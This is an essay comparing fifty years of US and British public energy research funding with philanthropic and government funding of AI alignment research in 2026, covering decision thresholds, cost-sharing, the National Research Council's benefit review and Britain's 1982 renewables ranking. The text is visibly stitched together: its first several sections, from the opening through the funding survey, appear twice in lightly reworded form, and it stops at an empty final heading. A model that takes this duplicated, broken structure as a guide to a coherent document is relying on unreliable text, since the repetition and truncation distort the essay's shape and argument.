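# What funders of AI alignment research can learn from public energy research programmes

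## The decisions that energy programmes and alignment funders face

Public energy research programmes are government efforts to develop ways of producing, storing and saving energy that private firms would not pay for on their own. The United States built a large programme after the 1973 oil embargo and has kept it going since, though its aims have changed several times. AI alignment research, a much younger field, is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do.

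Alignment funders and energy officials both have to choose among approaches that nobody has yet shown to work. Energy officials have been doing this for fifty years, and many of their choices are now old enough that we know how they turned out.

### Fifty years of public energy research

The US government funded energy research long before 1973, but only a narrow range of it. Between 1948 and 1977 it spent about $51.6 billion on nuclear energy research and $17.1 billion on fossil fuels, in 2016 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018). Renewable energy got about $1.7 billion, nearly all of it after 1972.

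Then the Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries cut off oil exports to the United States. The first government reports proposing an energy research agenda appeared within weeks, according to *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), the National Research Council's congressionally ordered review of what the research had achieved. In December 1974 Congress passed the Federal Nonnuclear Energy Research and Development Act, in which it compared the task to the Manhattan and Apollo projects and foresaw federal spending of $20 billion or more over ten years. In 1975 President Ford created the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which took over the Atomic Energy Commission and programmes from other agencies. In late 1977 ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy (DOE).

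DOE's energy research budget rose quickly to a peak of about $8.6 billion in fiscal 1979, in 2016 dollars, then fell almost as quickly to about $2.0 billion a year by the late 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service. It recovered to nearly $4.5 billion by fiscal 2018, with a one-year spike of $13 billion in 2009 from that year's stimulus law. From 1978 to 2018, nuclear energy received 37% of the total, fossil fuels 24%, renewables 18%, energy efficiency 16% and electric systems 6%.

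From 1978 to 1999, the period the National Research Council studied, the federal government budgeted $91.5 billion for energy research, about a third of the national total. Private firms spent the rest, though federal regulation and tax incentives steered much of their spending. The $91.5 billion is in 2000 dollars, so it is not directly comparable with the figures above.

Officials also kept changing the goals of the research. President Nixon's Project Independence aimed to end the country's reliance on foreign energy altogether. That quickly proved impractical, but officials still wanted to import less oil. This led to large, expensive plants for making liquid fuel from coal and oil shale, and in 1980 to a Synthetic Fuels Corporation. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, trusted markets to manage supply and wanted government to limit itself to long-term research. Large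 demonstrations nearly disappeared, and the corporation soon closed. In the late 1980s the government put money into cleaner ways of burning coal, and after 1992 into renewables and efficiency. Only towards the end of the 1990s did DOE's planners begin to treat the projects as a portfolio in which they expected some to fail.

Energy projects from these years often ended because policy changed, so the end of a project's funding is weak evidence about whether its idea was any good.

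### From the laboratory to the demonstration plant

Energy technologies tend to go through three stages before anyone sells them, and each stage costs far more than the one before. In coal liquefaction, which turns coal into liquid fuel, chemists first find out in the laboratory whether a reaction works. Engineers then run the process continuously at small scale in a pilot plant, where they learn what clogs, what corrodes and what needs more heat than expected. The third stage is a demonstration plant, close to commercial size, built largely to show what the fuel costs and whether a private firm might build the next plant without help.

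The last stage can take up much of a programme's budget. DOE's fossil energy office received about $15 billion for research, development and demonstration between 1978 and 2000. The National Research Council found that coal conversion and use took 58% of the office's spending, and that roughly half of this, more than a quarter of the total, went on building and operating commercial-scale liquefaction and gasification plants from 1978 to 1981.

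Who decides depends on the size of the bill. At the laboratory stage the agency itself chooses, giving grants and contracts to national laboratories, universities and companies. For demonstration projects, a term that in the 1974 Act includes pilot plants, Congress set thresholds according to the federal share of construction costs:

- Up to $25 million, the head of the agency can go ahead.
- Between $25 million and $50 million, the agency must send Congress a full report and then wait sixty days before spending anything.
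- Above $50 million, Congress has to pass a law authorising the project.

The thresholds were still the same in the Act as amended to 2020, so as prices rose, steadily smaller projects in real terms had to go to Congress. Congress also asked applicants to describe their earlier pilot plant experience, estimate costs, and submit plans for using the plant if the demonstration succeeded and for dismantling it if it failed.

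Private partners also have a say, because they pay part of the cost. The 1992 cost-sharing rule, *42 USC 13542*, requires partners outside the federal government to pay at least 20% of the cost of a research and development project and at least 50% of the cost of a demonstration. The Secretary of Energy can waive the 20% for basic research. The logic is that a firm should be willing to help pay for a nearly finished technology it expects to profit from, but nobody expects it to pay for basic science that its competitors can use.

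### What alignment research is

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that alignment research is needed because methods that work on today's models may not work on more capable and more autonomous ones. Researchers are tackling this problem through several research agendas, each a line of work built on one main idea. Four of these agendas show the range.

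- Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, a bit like debugging a program that nobody wrote by hand.
- Debate belongs to a family of methods called scalable oversight, which are meant for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue against each other, and the hope is that a human judge can then spot mistakes that he or she would have missed alone.
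- Learning theorists look for mathematics that predicts what a neural network will pick up from its training, and when in training it is easiest to influence.
- AI control researchers assume that a model might be untrustworthy, and design monitoring and restrictions so that it could do little damage if it were.

Some of AISI's grantees work on agendas further from the mainstream. They include economists who apply the theory of incentives to AI systems, and LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio that is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

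Resolution, a new non-profit that grew partly out of AISI's alignment team, describes its plan as a portfolio of bets "all of which could fail", and its founders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. They would like what they call an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerably low level, given enough data and training time. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution is not trying to produce one for neural networks. It hopes to prove theorems under simplifying assumptions and then move real training closer to the conditions in which the theorems hold.

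### Who pays for alignment research in 2026

AI companies, philanthropic funders and governments all pay, and the amounts are very uneven.

The companies mostly pay their own staff. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to outside researchers in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and described its in-house investment there as heavy. The philanthropic and government sums below exclude the companies' in-house work, so they understate total spending, possibly by a lot.

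Among philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, has published the largest figures. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Some of this money went to work that isn't strictly alignment research, such as $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. But the funder's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, and the control researchers at Redwood Research got more than $70 million over two years.

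The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit side of OpenAI, has become a second large source of funding. Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. The programme covers model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so the share for alignment could be small.

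Government funding is much smaller. The best-known public fund is AISI's £27 million Alignment Project, which announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, chosen from more than 800 applications. Only part of the money is public. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropies. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's share, the fund is worth about $36 million, less than a quarter of the grant to Resolution. AISI had planned a second round for the summer of 2026, but now says on the fund's page, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. In Canada, CIFAR, a research organisation that runs part of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's work, has funded four one-year projects through the Alignment Project at $165,000 each.

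The private funders also decide much faster than Congress ever let DOE decide. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, with $108 million firm and $52 million conditional on hiring and computing needs. Today's $160 million is roughly $25 million in 1974 dollars, the level at which an energy demonstration then had to wait before Congress for sixty days. I don't think this difference shows carelessness by the private funders or red tape in government.

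## The decisions that energy programmes and alignment funders face

Through public energy research programmes, governments fund work on producing, storing and saving energy that private firms would not fund themselves. The United States built a large programme after the 1973 oil embargo and has kept it going since, though its aims have changed several times. AI alignment research is a much younger field that works on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do.

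Alignment funders and energy officials both have to choose among approaches that nobody has yet shown to work. Energy officials have been doing this for fifty years, and many of their choices are now old enough to judge.

### Fifty years of public energy research

The US government funded energy research long before 1973, but only a narrow range of it. Between 1948 and 1977 it spent about $51.6 billion on nuclear energy research and $17.1 billion on fossil fuels, in 2016 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018). Renewable energy received about $1.7 billion, essentially all of it from 1973 on.

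Within weeks of the Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries cutting off oil exports to the United States, the first government reports proposing an energy research agenda appeared, according to *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), a National Research Council review that Congress ordered of what the research had achieved. In December 1974 Congress passed the Federal Nonnuclear Energy Research and Development Act, which declared that the task needed a commitment like those made to the Manhattan and Apollo projects and perhaps $20 billion or more of federal money over ten years. In 1975 President Ford created the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which took over the Atomic Energy Commission and various programmes from other agencies. ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy (DOE) in late 1977.

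According to the Congressional Research Service, DOE's energy research budget rose fast to a peak of about $8.6 billion in fiscal 1979 (in 2016 dollars), then fell almost as fast, to about $2.0 billion a year by the late 1990s. It recovered to nearly $4.5 billion by fiscal 2018, with a one-year spike of $13 billion in 2009 from that year's stimulus law. From 1978 to 2018, nuclear energy received 37% of the total, fossil fuels 24%, renewables 18%, energy efficiency 16% and electric systems 6%.

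The National Research Council estimated that the federal government spent $91.5 billion on energy research from 1978 to 1999 (in 2000 dollars, so not directly comparable with the figures above). This was about a third of the country's spending on energy research. Private firms spent the rest, though federal regulation and tax incentives steered much of it.

Officials also kept changing their minds about what the research was for. President Nixon's Project Independence aimed to end all reliance on foreign energy. That quickly proved impractical, but officials still wanted to import less oil, so they funded large, expensive projects to make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale, and in 1980 the government created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. The Reagan administration, which took office the next year, trusted markets to manage supply and wanted government to limit itself to long-term research.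 Large demonstration projects nearly disappeared, and the corporation soon closed. In the late 1980s money went into cleaner ways of burning coal, and after 1992 into renewables and efficiency. DOE's planners did not begin to treat all its projects as a portfolio, in which they expected some to fail, until the late 1990s.

An energy project in these years could lose its funding because policy had changed, so the loss of funding alone is weak evidence of whether the idea was good.

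### From the laboratory to the demonstration plant

Energy technologies tend to go through three stages before anyone sells them, and each stage usually costs far more than the one before. In coal liquefaction, for example, which turns coal into liquid fuel, chemists first find out in the laboratory whether a reaction works. Engineers then run the process continuously at small scale in a pilot plant, where they learn what clogs, what corrodes and what needs more heat than they expected. The third stage is a demonstration plant close to commercial size, built largely to show what the fuel costs and whether a private firm might build the next plant without help.

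The last stage of an energy programme, building and running commercial-scale plants, can take up much of its budget. DOE's fossil energy office received about $15 billion for research, development and demonstration between 1978 and 2000. The National Research Council found that 58% of the spending went to coal conversion and use, and that roughly half of that went to building and operating commercial-scale liquefaction and gasification plants from 1978 to 1981. Those plants therefore took more than a quarter of the 22-year total in four years.

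Who decides depends on the size of the bill. At the laboratory stage the agency itself chooses, giving grants and contracts to national laboratories, universities and companies. For demonstration projects, a term that in the 1974 Act includes pilot plants, Congress set thresholds according to the federal share of construction costs:

- Up to $25 million, the head of the agency can go ahead.
- Between $25 million and $50 million, the agency must send Congress a full report and then wait sixty days before spending anything.
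- Above $50 million, Congress has to pass a law authorising the project.

The thresholds were still the same in the Act as amended to 2020, so inflation has sent steadily smaller projects to Congress. Congress also told the agency to ask applicants for details of their earlier pilot plant experience, cost estimates, and plans for using the plant if the demonstration succeeded and dismantling it if it failed.

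Private partners also have a say, because they pay part of the cost. Under the cost-sharing rule of 1992, *42 USC 13542*, partners outside the federal government must pay at least 20% of the cost of a research and development project and at least 50% for a demonstration. The Secretary of Energy can waive the 20% requirement for basic research. The reason is probably that a firm that expects to profit from a nearly finished technology should be willing to invest in it, while few firms will pay for basic science that their competitors can use.

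### What alignment research is

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that the field is needed because methods that work on today's models may not hold up on more capable and more autonomous ones. Researchers are addressing this problem through several research agendas, each a line of work built on one main idea. Four of them show the range.

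- Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, a bit like debugging a program that nobody wrote by hand.
- Debate belongs to a family of methods called scalable oversight, for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue against each other, and the hope is that a human judge can then spot mistakes that he or she would have missed alone.
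- Learning theorists look for mathematics that predicts what a neural network will pick up from its training, and when in training it is easiest to influence.
- AI control researchers assume that a model might be untrustworthy, and design monitoring and restrictions so that it could do little damage if it were.

AISI funds some agendas that are further from the mainstream. Its grantees include economists who apply the theory of incentives to AI systems, and LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them.

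Resolution, a new non-profit that grew partly out of AISI's own alignment team, describes its plan as a portfolio of bets "all of which could fail", and its founders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. They would like what they call an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerably low level, given enough data and training time. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove theorems under simplifying assumptions and then move real training closer to the conditions in which the theorems hold, and is not trying to produce an asymptotic guarantee for neural networks.

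### Who pays for alignment research in 2026

AI companies, philanthropic funders and governments all pay, in very uneven amounts.

AI companies fund alignment research mostly by paying their own staff. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said it invests heavily in in-house work and announced a $7.5 million grant for outside researchers. The philanthropic and government sums that follow exclude in-house work, so they understate total spending on alignment research, possibly by a lot.

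Among philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has published the clearest figures. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Not all of this is alignment research in the strict sense. For example, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, got $68 million over three years. But the funder's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, and grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control.

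The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit side of OpenAI, has become another large source of funding. Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Model safety is one of four areas in that programme, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so alignment's share could be small.

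Government funding is much smaller. AISI's Alignment Project, a £27 million fund, received more than 800 applications and announced its first 60 grants in February 2026. Only part of the fund is public money. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropies. At that exchange rate the whole fund is worth about $36 million, less than a quarter of the grant to Resolution. AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026, but later wrote on the fund's page, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. In Canada, the research organisation CIFAR has funded four projects as part of the same coalition, at $165,000 each for a year.

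Private funders can also decide much faster than Congress let DOE decide. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, with $108 million firm and $52 million conditional on the recipients' hiring and computing needs. Allowing for inflation, $160 million today is worth roughly what $25 million was in 1974. At that level, an energy demonstration had to be laid before Congress for sixty days. Coefficient Giving is moving quickly because it thinks AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years.

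Alignment funding depends on the fortunes of the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of donations depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that major donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this exposure might be fine, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had crashed. Energy research budgets similarly rose with the oil shock and shrank through the 1980s as it passed. The cuts made sense to the extent that the problem had really gone away.

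### Why compare them

The National Research Council justified public research by the benefits that private firms cannot capture, and in the 1974 Act Congress told officials to look for urgent needs, high risk and too little private capital. Alignment research meets these criteria only partly, because AI companies have their own reasons to want models that do as intended. Critics of the companies complain more about the narrow range of their safety research than about the amount. Resolution's founders believe that this research has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical, though they accept that people with close access to the newest models are best placed to tackle some problems.

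Energy specialists disagreed in much the same way. Critics attacked ERDA's first research plan, in 1975, for neglecting conservation in favour of new supply, and the argument continued through the 1980s. Nobody could settle it by looking at results, because there were none yet. Even in 2001, some of the projects under review had not had time to deliver what their backers expected. Alignment funders face a similar problem because the systems that matter most do not exist yet, and current models are an easier test of whether a method works.

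There are real differences, the main ones being that alignment has no market price to aim at and may have years where energy had decades. An energy lesson therefore needs checking before anyone borrows it. So does the verdict on the original decision, since a good bet can fail and a bad one can get lucky. But the decisions themselves are recognisably the same, and a funder meets them in roughly this order:

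1. Which ideas to reject because they would cost too much, when the cost estimate is itself a guess about an immature technology.
2. Which proposals to back when the experts reading them disagree.
3. How widely to spread the money. The Alignment Project gave 60 grants of at most £1 million each, while Coefficient Giving put $160 million into one organisation, which is itself meant to hold many bets.
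4. When to spend: now, while the field is short of experienced people, or later, when researchers know more but may have less time.
5. When to stop paying for something that has not worked yet.
6. What to keep from an idea after its funding ends, so that somebody can pick it up again if conditions change.

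## How to judge a past funding decision

To learn from a past decision, a funder has to work out whether it was a good one, and the result alone is not enough to tell. Suppose a $10 million project has a one-in-ten chance of producing something worth $300 million. The expected benefit is $30 million, so the project is a good bet, even though it will produce nothing nine times out of ten. A reviewer who looked only at results would usually blame the official who approved it. The same reviewer would praise an official who spent $10 million on a one-in-a-hundred chance of the same prize and happened to win, although the expected benefit was only $3 million.

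A fairer way to judge a funding decision is to consider what the funder knew or could easily have found out at the time, and what else the money could have bought.

### Two kinds of error

A funder can stop a project that would have worked or keep paying for one that won't, and nobody can rule out both mistakes. A funder who never ends a project avoids the first mistake, while one who ends every project at its first setback wastes little money on projects that fail.

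Funding a project for too long is a much easier mistake to see than stopping too early, because the spending is on record. The National Research Council's committee found several DOE programmes that continued after missing their technical milestones. One was on magnetohydrodynamics, a way of generating electricity from a hot, electrically conducting gas, which Congress kept funding for years after DOE had stopped requesting money for it. When a funder stops too early, little money has been spent, and usually nobody finds out what the project would have achieved unless someone else, often in another country, continues with the same idea.

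Funding a project for too long loses whatever the money would have achieved elsewhere. Stopping too early can lose the whole value of a technology, though the loss is smaller if another developer supplies it later. This difference is a decent reason to be patient with cheap laboratory projects, but a much weaker one for demonstration plants, where each extra year is expensive.

The committee studied programmes that DOE had funded, including some that DOE later ended, but not the proposals that DOE had turned down. Its evidence is therefore much better on programmes that ran too long than on ideas that DOE never funded.

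### Realised, option and knowledge benefits

The committee had to judge whether two decades of research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels had been worth the money. It thought that simply subtracting costs from benefits would miss too much, because research can be useful even if nobody buys the resulting technology. So it sorted benefits into three types, according to whether the technology worked and whether economic and policy conditions favoured its use.

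| Economic and policy conditions | Technology developed | Still in development | Development failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will favour its use | Realised benefit | Knowledge benefit | Knowledge benefit |
| Might come to favour its use | Option benefit | Knowledge benefit | Knowledge benefit |
| Will not favour its use | Knowledge benefit | Knowledge benefit | Knowledge benefit |

Window glass with a coating that reduces heat loss was a realised benefit because people were buying it. A system that turns coal into gas before burning it was an option benefit because it was technically ready, but utilities would not want it until the energy market changed. A gas-fired heat pump built around a Stirling engine counted as a failure, though engineers learned something from it. DOE spent $30.2 million on the heat pump and ended the project twice, in 1982 and 1992.

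The committee then divided each type of benefit into economic, environmental and security benefits. Security here mostly meant protection against oil shocks and power cuts. One technology could appear in several cells of the resulting grid.

The grid shows a technology's status on the day someone fills it in. In 2001 the committee cited DOE's work on advanced batteries for electric vehicles, which had cost $376 million, as an example of research with mainly knowledge benefits. Electric cars now have a mass market, so a reviewer today would probably move batteries into the realised column. Deciding how much of the credit should go to DOE is a separate and harder task.

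### What the review found

The committee filled in the grid for 39 case studies. The 22 on fossil energy covered nearly $11 billion of the fossil office's $15 billion. The 17 on energy efficiency covered only $1.6 billion of $7.3 billion, because that programme consisted of many small projects.

The National Research Council estimated that the efficiency programmes it reviewed had produced about $30 billion in realised economic benefits, in 1999 dollars, against roughly $7 billion spent on the whole efficiency programme. Nearly all of the $30 billion came from three building technologies:

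| Technology | DOE's research cost | Estimated net savings |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic ballasts, which regulate the current in fluorescent lamps | $6 million | $15 billion |
| Heat-retaining window glass | $4 million | $8 billion |
| More efficient refrigerator compressors | $1.6 million | $7 billion |

Projects that received less than $12 million of DOE money accounted for almost the entire return. Realised economic benefits from the other efficiency cases that the committee valued in dollars totalled about $0.4 billion.

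The fossil programmes produced nearly $11 billion in realised economic benefits, about what the reviewed programmes had cost, and the later ones did better than the earlier ones. Some of the benefit was money that companies saved because research had shown that stricter environmental rules were unnecessary. The committee also estimated environmental benefits of $60 billion to $90 billion across both areas, much of that from a single fossil energy programme that cut nitrogen oxide emissions.

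The environmental and security figures are much less certain than the economic ones, because the economic figures start from electricity and fuel that people did not have to buy. For the efficiency cases, the committee valued a tonne of avoided sulphur dioxide at $100 to $7,500, and a barrel of oil saved at $3 to $20 for reducing the cost of a price shock.

### Who deserves the credit

The $30 billion is the total benefit from everyone's work on these technologies, not DOE's share. Manufacturers also invested, but the committee did not know how much they spent on the ballasts or the glass. Utilities paid customers to buy efficient models, and state and federal standards then pushed the least efficient products off the market. The National Research Council said the returns in buildings depended on these incentives and standards as well as on the research. In most cases, it found no reliable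 way to quantify DOE's contribution.

The committee made one rough correction, by assuming that DOE's money had brought each innovation to market five years earlier than otherwise. The new refrigerator compressors, for example, reached the market in 1981, and the committee assumed that something similar would have appeared by 1986 anyway. It estimated how a product had spread, shifted that spread five years later, and counted only the difference in savings. For window glass, this cut the estimated savings from $37 billion to $8 billion.

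The five-year head start is an unmeasured judgement, but the conclusion would hold even if the true figure were much shorter. If the savings are roughly proportional to the length of the head start, the three products would have covered the whole $7 billion efficiency budget by arriving only a little over a year early.

DOE's own evaluations had been more generous than the committee's. DOE credited its new window glass with too much energy saving because it ignored what the next best product would have saved. It also claimed that its advanced gas turbine programme had effects on commercial turbines that the committee thought unjustified. Managers used different methods and assumptions from one programme to the next. The committee did not accuse anyone of dishonesty, but an agency whose budget depends on its results has a reason to prefer assumptions that make those results look better. The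 committee recommended that outside reviewers with no connection to the programmes check the estimates.

The committee also wrote that who deserves the credit matters much less than whether the public benefits exceed the public costs. This is reasonable for a legislature deciding whether the money was wasted, but less helpful to a funder choosing the next grant. If a manufacturer would have developed the same window at the same time without the grant, the public would still have had the benefit, and the money could have gone to something else.

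### Britain's 1982 ranking and the electricity supply of 2025

The American review assessed each programme separately. British officials ranked several energy sources against each other and stated the period they had in mind, which allows a different kind of test.

After the 1973 oil shock the British government funded research on wave, wind, tidal, solar and geothermal power. The Energy Technology Support Unit (ETSU), based at the Harwell atomic research laboratory, did much of the assessment for the UK Department of Energy. A minister told the House of Commons that ETSU's *Strategic Review of the Renewable Energy Technologies* examined the prospects of these sources "in the period to 2025" (Hansard, 1982). The analysts compared the likely cost of energy from each source with its likely value in nine possible futures, which varied in fuel prices, energy demand and the pace of nuclear construction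 (Davies, Cloke and colleagues, *Wave Energy*, 1985).

Elliott's *Ruling Out the Waves* reproduces the resulting categories. Category A technologies were economically attractive already or soon would be, and had a fairly clear route to use. Category B technologies were also attractive, but something in the market might hold them back. Category C technologies were further from use, and more research might improve their prospects. Category D technologies would pay off only in the very long term and if conventional energy became very expensive.

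The table shows how much electricity each of the five large sources generated in 2025. The wind figures come from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Renewable sources of energy* (2026).

| Source | 1982 category | 1982 cost estimate (pence per kWh) | Generation in 2025 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | A | 1.9–4.3 | 34.4 |
| Tidal | A | 2.8–3.1 | Close to zero |
| Offshore wind | C | 3.1–7 | 52.0 |
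| Hot dry rock geothermal | C | 4–5.2 | 0 |
| Wave | D | 4–12 | Close to zero |

ETSU also estimated how much electricity each source could ultimately supply, but those figures are unreliable in the surviving scan of Elliott's report. The scan lists onshore wind at 50 TWh a year, or 20% of national consumption, which implies total consumption of 250 TWh. Tidal power's 13 TWh would then be about 5%, but the scan has 15%, and offshore wind's 149 TWh would be about 60%, but the scan has 50%. The categories are more reliable, since Elliott's text confirms the top and bottom ones.

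The department's commentary gives no separate output for wave or tidal power. The *2025 UK Ocean Energy Review* reports that developers have contracts for just over 120 MW of tidal stream turbines, to be installed by 2029. At full output all year, these would produce about 1 TWh, some 2% of what offshore wind already supplies. Tidal stream is also a different technology from the barrages that dominated British thinking in 1982, such as the one proposed across the Severn estuary but never built. The review describes British wave power as being in testing and early-stage development.

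Geothermal power supplied none of Britain's electricity in 2025. The country's first geothermal power plant began generating at United Downs in Cornwall in February 2026, according to Envirotec's *Geothermal electricity generation commences at United Downs* (2026). It will produce about 3 MW, roughly 0.01% of national demand, according to Newcastle University's *UK's first geothermal power plant*.

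ETSU's analysts put one winner in the top category and one in the third, and they put a source that has produced almost nothing last. This sounds moderately good, but five results are too few to tell skill from luck. A random ranking of the five sources would put one of the three that came to little in last place 60% of the time. In five out of six of those cases, it would also put at least one kind of wind power in the top two, so it would do both half the time. The analysts certainly knew more than a random ranking would reflect, but this result can't prove it.

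### What the ranking was for

It is also unfair to judge the categories as forecasts of output. Category C meant "not yet, and research may help", which was a good description of offshore wind in 1982. Offshore wind's output did not overtake onshore wind's until 2019, and has roughly tripled since 2015. If anyone made a mistake about offshore wind, it was probably in how the government used the ranking.

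In April 1982 the Advisory Council on Research and Development (ACORD), which advised the energy secretary, recommended ending work on offshore wind, wave power, active solar heating and biogas, apart from writing up the results, and ministers agreed. Elliott found that the department had settled on a smaller total budget, £11–12 million a year, before the council met. Yet hot dry rock geothermal got £3 million for 1982–83, almost as much as the £3.2 million for all wind power. It was in the same category as offshore wind, so the category alone can't explain why the two were treated differently.

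A second review, in 1985, was less accurate. ACORD called onshore wind, tidal and geothermal power promising, and put offshore wind and photovoltaics (solar panels that make electricity) among the "long shots". In 2025, offshore wind and solar panels generated 72.1 TWh, or 47% of British renewable electricity, of which solar supplied 20.1 TWh. Of the three sources ACORD called promising, only onshore wind has supplied much.

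Even here the reviewers had some excuse. They were judging costs against the department's fuel price projections, and the reasons for buying renewable power later changed. Wilson (2012), in *A history of the UK renewable energy programme, 1974-88*, argues that renewables might have disappeared in Britain at the end of the 1980s if climate change had not provided a new reason to support them. Large subsidies followed. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, solar panels made up 1% of Britain's renewable capacity before the government began paying households and businesses for the panels' output in 2010, and about a third by the end of 2025. A reviewer in 1985 could have been right about what solar power cost then but badly wrong about how much Britain would build.

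Evaluators can instead judge how officials made the decision. The House of Commons energy committee did this in 1984, when it criticised the way the department had run down the wave programme, although nobody could yet know whether wave power would succeed. Elliott, who sympathised strongly with the wave researchers, accepted that the official view might prove correct.

### What it cost to stop offshore wind

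Offshore wind is now Britain's largest source of renewable electricity, so the 1982 decision looks like a clear case of stopping something that would have worked. The evidence at the time was encouraging. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company that generated most of the power in England and Wales, had studied offshore sites with several partners from 1979. Wilson reports that they judged a turbine with a 60-metre rotor feasible at sea and estimated that offshore wind could supply 200 TWh a year at about 4p per kWh.

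After the government stopped its offshore wind research, developers still built offshore wind farms in Britain, mostly with turbines from continental European manufacturers. To judge what Britain lost by stopping, we would have to know what the research would have added. The onshore programme gives a hint, because the government continued it.

That programme went badly. Its main product was a 3 MW turbine on Orkney, which the energy secretary inaugurated in November 1987, almost ten years after the first reference design. By then Danish manufacturers had shown that the immediate market was for much smaller machines. The Glasgow engineering firm James Howden did build smaller turbines, largely outside the government programme, and won an order for 75 of them in California. Howden rushed the order to meet a tax deadline and the blades broke, at an estimated cost of more than £13 million. The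 firm left the industry in 1989.

More money for offshore research would probably have gone to many of the same firms and officials, so it might only have produced another expensive prototype. Peter Jamieson, an engineer who worked on Howden's turbines, instead blamed the lack of government support and thought Denmark had set out to grow an industry in a way that Britain had not. If he is right, a patient and better-designed programme could have given Britain a share of a large export business. Britain's plausible loss from stopping therefore ranges from almost nothing to an industry, and the electricity figures for 2025 do not narrow that range.

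Britain also gained something by waiting, because other countries paid for much of the early learning. A funder can rely on this only if someone else will continue the work.

### Hindsight and famous cases

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know how something turned out, to think that it was always going to turn out that way. The estimate of 4p per kWh for offshore wind now looks like a missed signal, but in 1981 some wave researchers also thought their machines could reach 4p or less, and ETSU's cost ranges for the two technologies overlapped. Nobody remembers the wave researchers' figure as a missed signal, because wave power did not take off. An official in 1982 had both estimates and did not know which to believe.

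Hindsight may have influenced the National Research Council too. It wrote that nobody can predict which projects in a portfolio will bring the big returns, but in the same chapter it said that the largest benefits, relative to cost, came from "precisely the areas" where one would expect public research to work best. Both can be true, since it is easier to guess a promising area than a promising project. The committee also had a sensible reason to expect public research to work well in building. No builder had more than 5% of the American market, so hardly any could afford research, and landlords had little reason to pay for improvements that cut their tenants' bills. But the same reasoning would have supported funding the Stirling heat pump, another building project, which cost far more than the three successful projects combined and failed.

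Funders can guard against hindsight by writing down their estimates before the result is known. If ETSU's analysts had given each technology a probability of supplying, say, 5% of British electricity by 2025, a reviewer could check the numbers now without having to reconstruct what anyone thought. A category like "long shot" is harder to check because it covers a 5% chance of success and perhaps a 20% chance too, and those deserve very different budgets.

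Case selection can mislead just as much. People retell the story of a rejected technology that came back because the ending is surprising, but they rarely tell the story of an idea that sensibly lost its funding and then failed. Someone who knew only the famous reversals in energy research would conclude that officials should almost never stop anything, while someone who knew only the famous expensive failures would conclude the opposite.

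The committee's efficiency cases have a version of this problem because they were not a random sample. Committee members picked them partly from their own knowledge of the programmes, to illustrate different kinds of benefit, different roles for government, and failures as well as successes. The building cases covered 5% of the building research budget. This selection does little to weaken the headline result, because the committee compared the benefits of a few projects with the cost of the entire programme. The $30 billion in benefits would exceed the $7 billion cost even if every unexamined project had produced nothing. But it is risky to infer from these cases how often an ordinary project succeeds. Three cases also account for so much of the benefit that a slightly different list could have given a very different total.

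### Reviewing alignment grants

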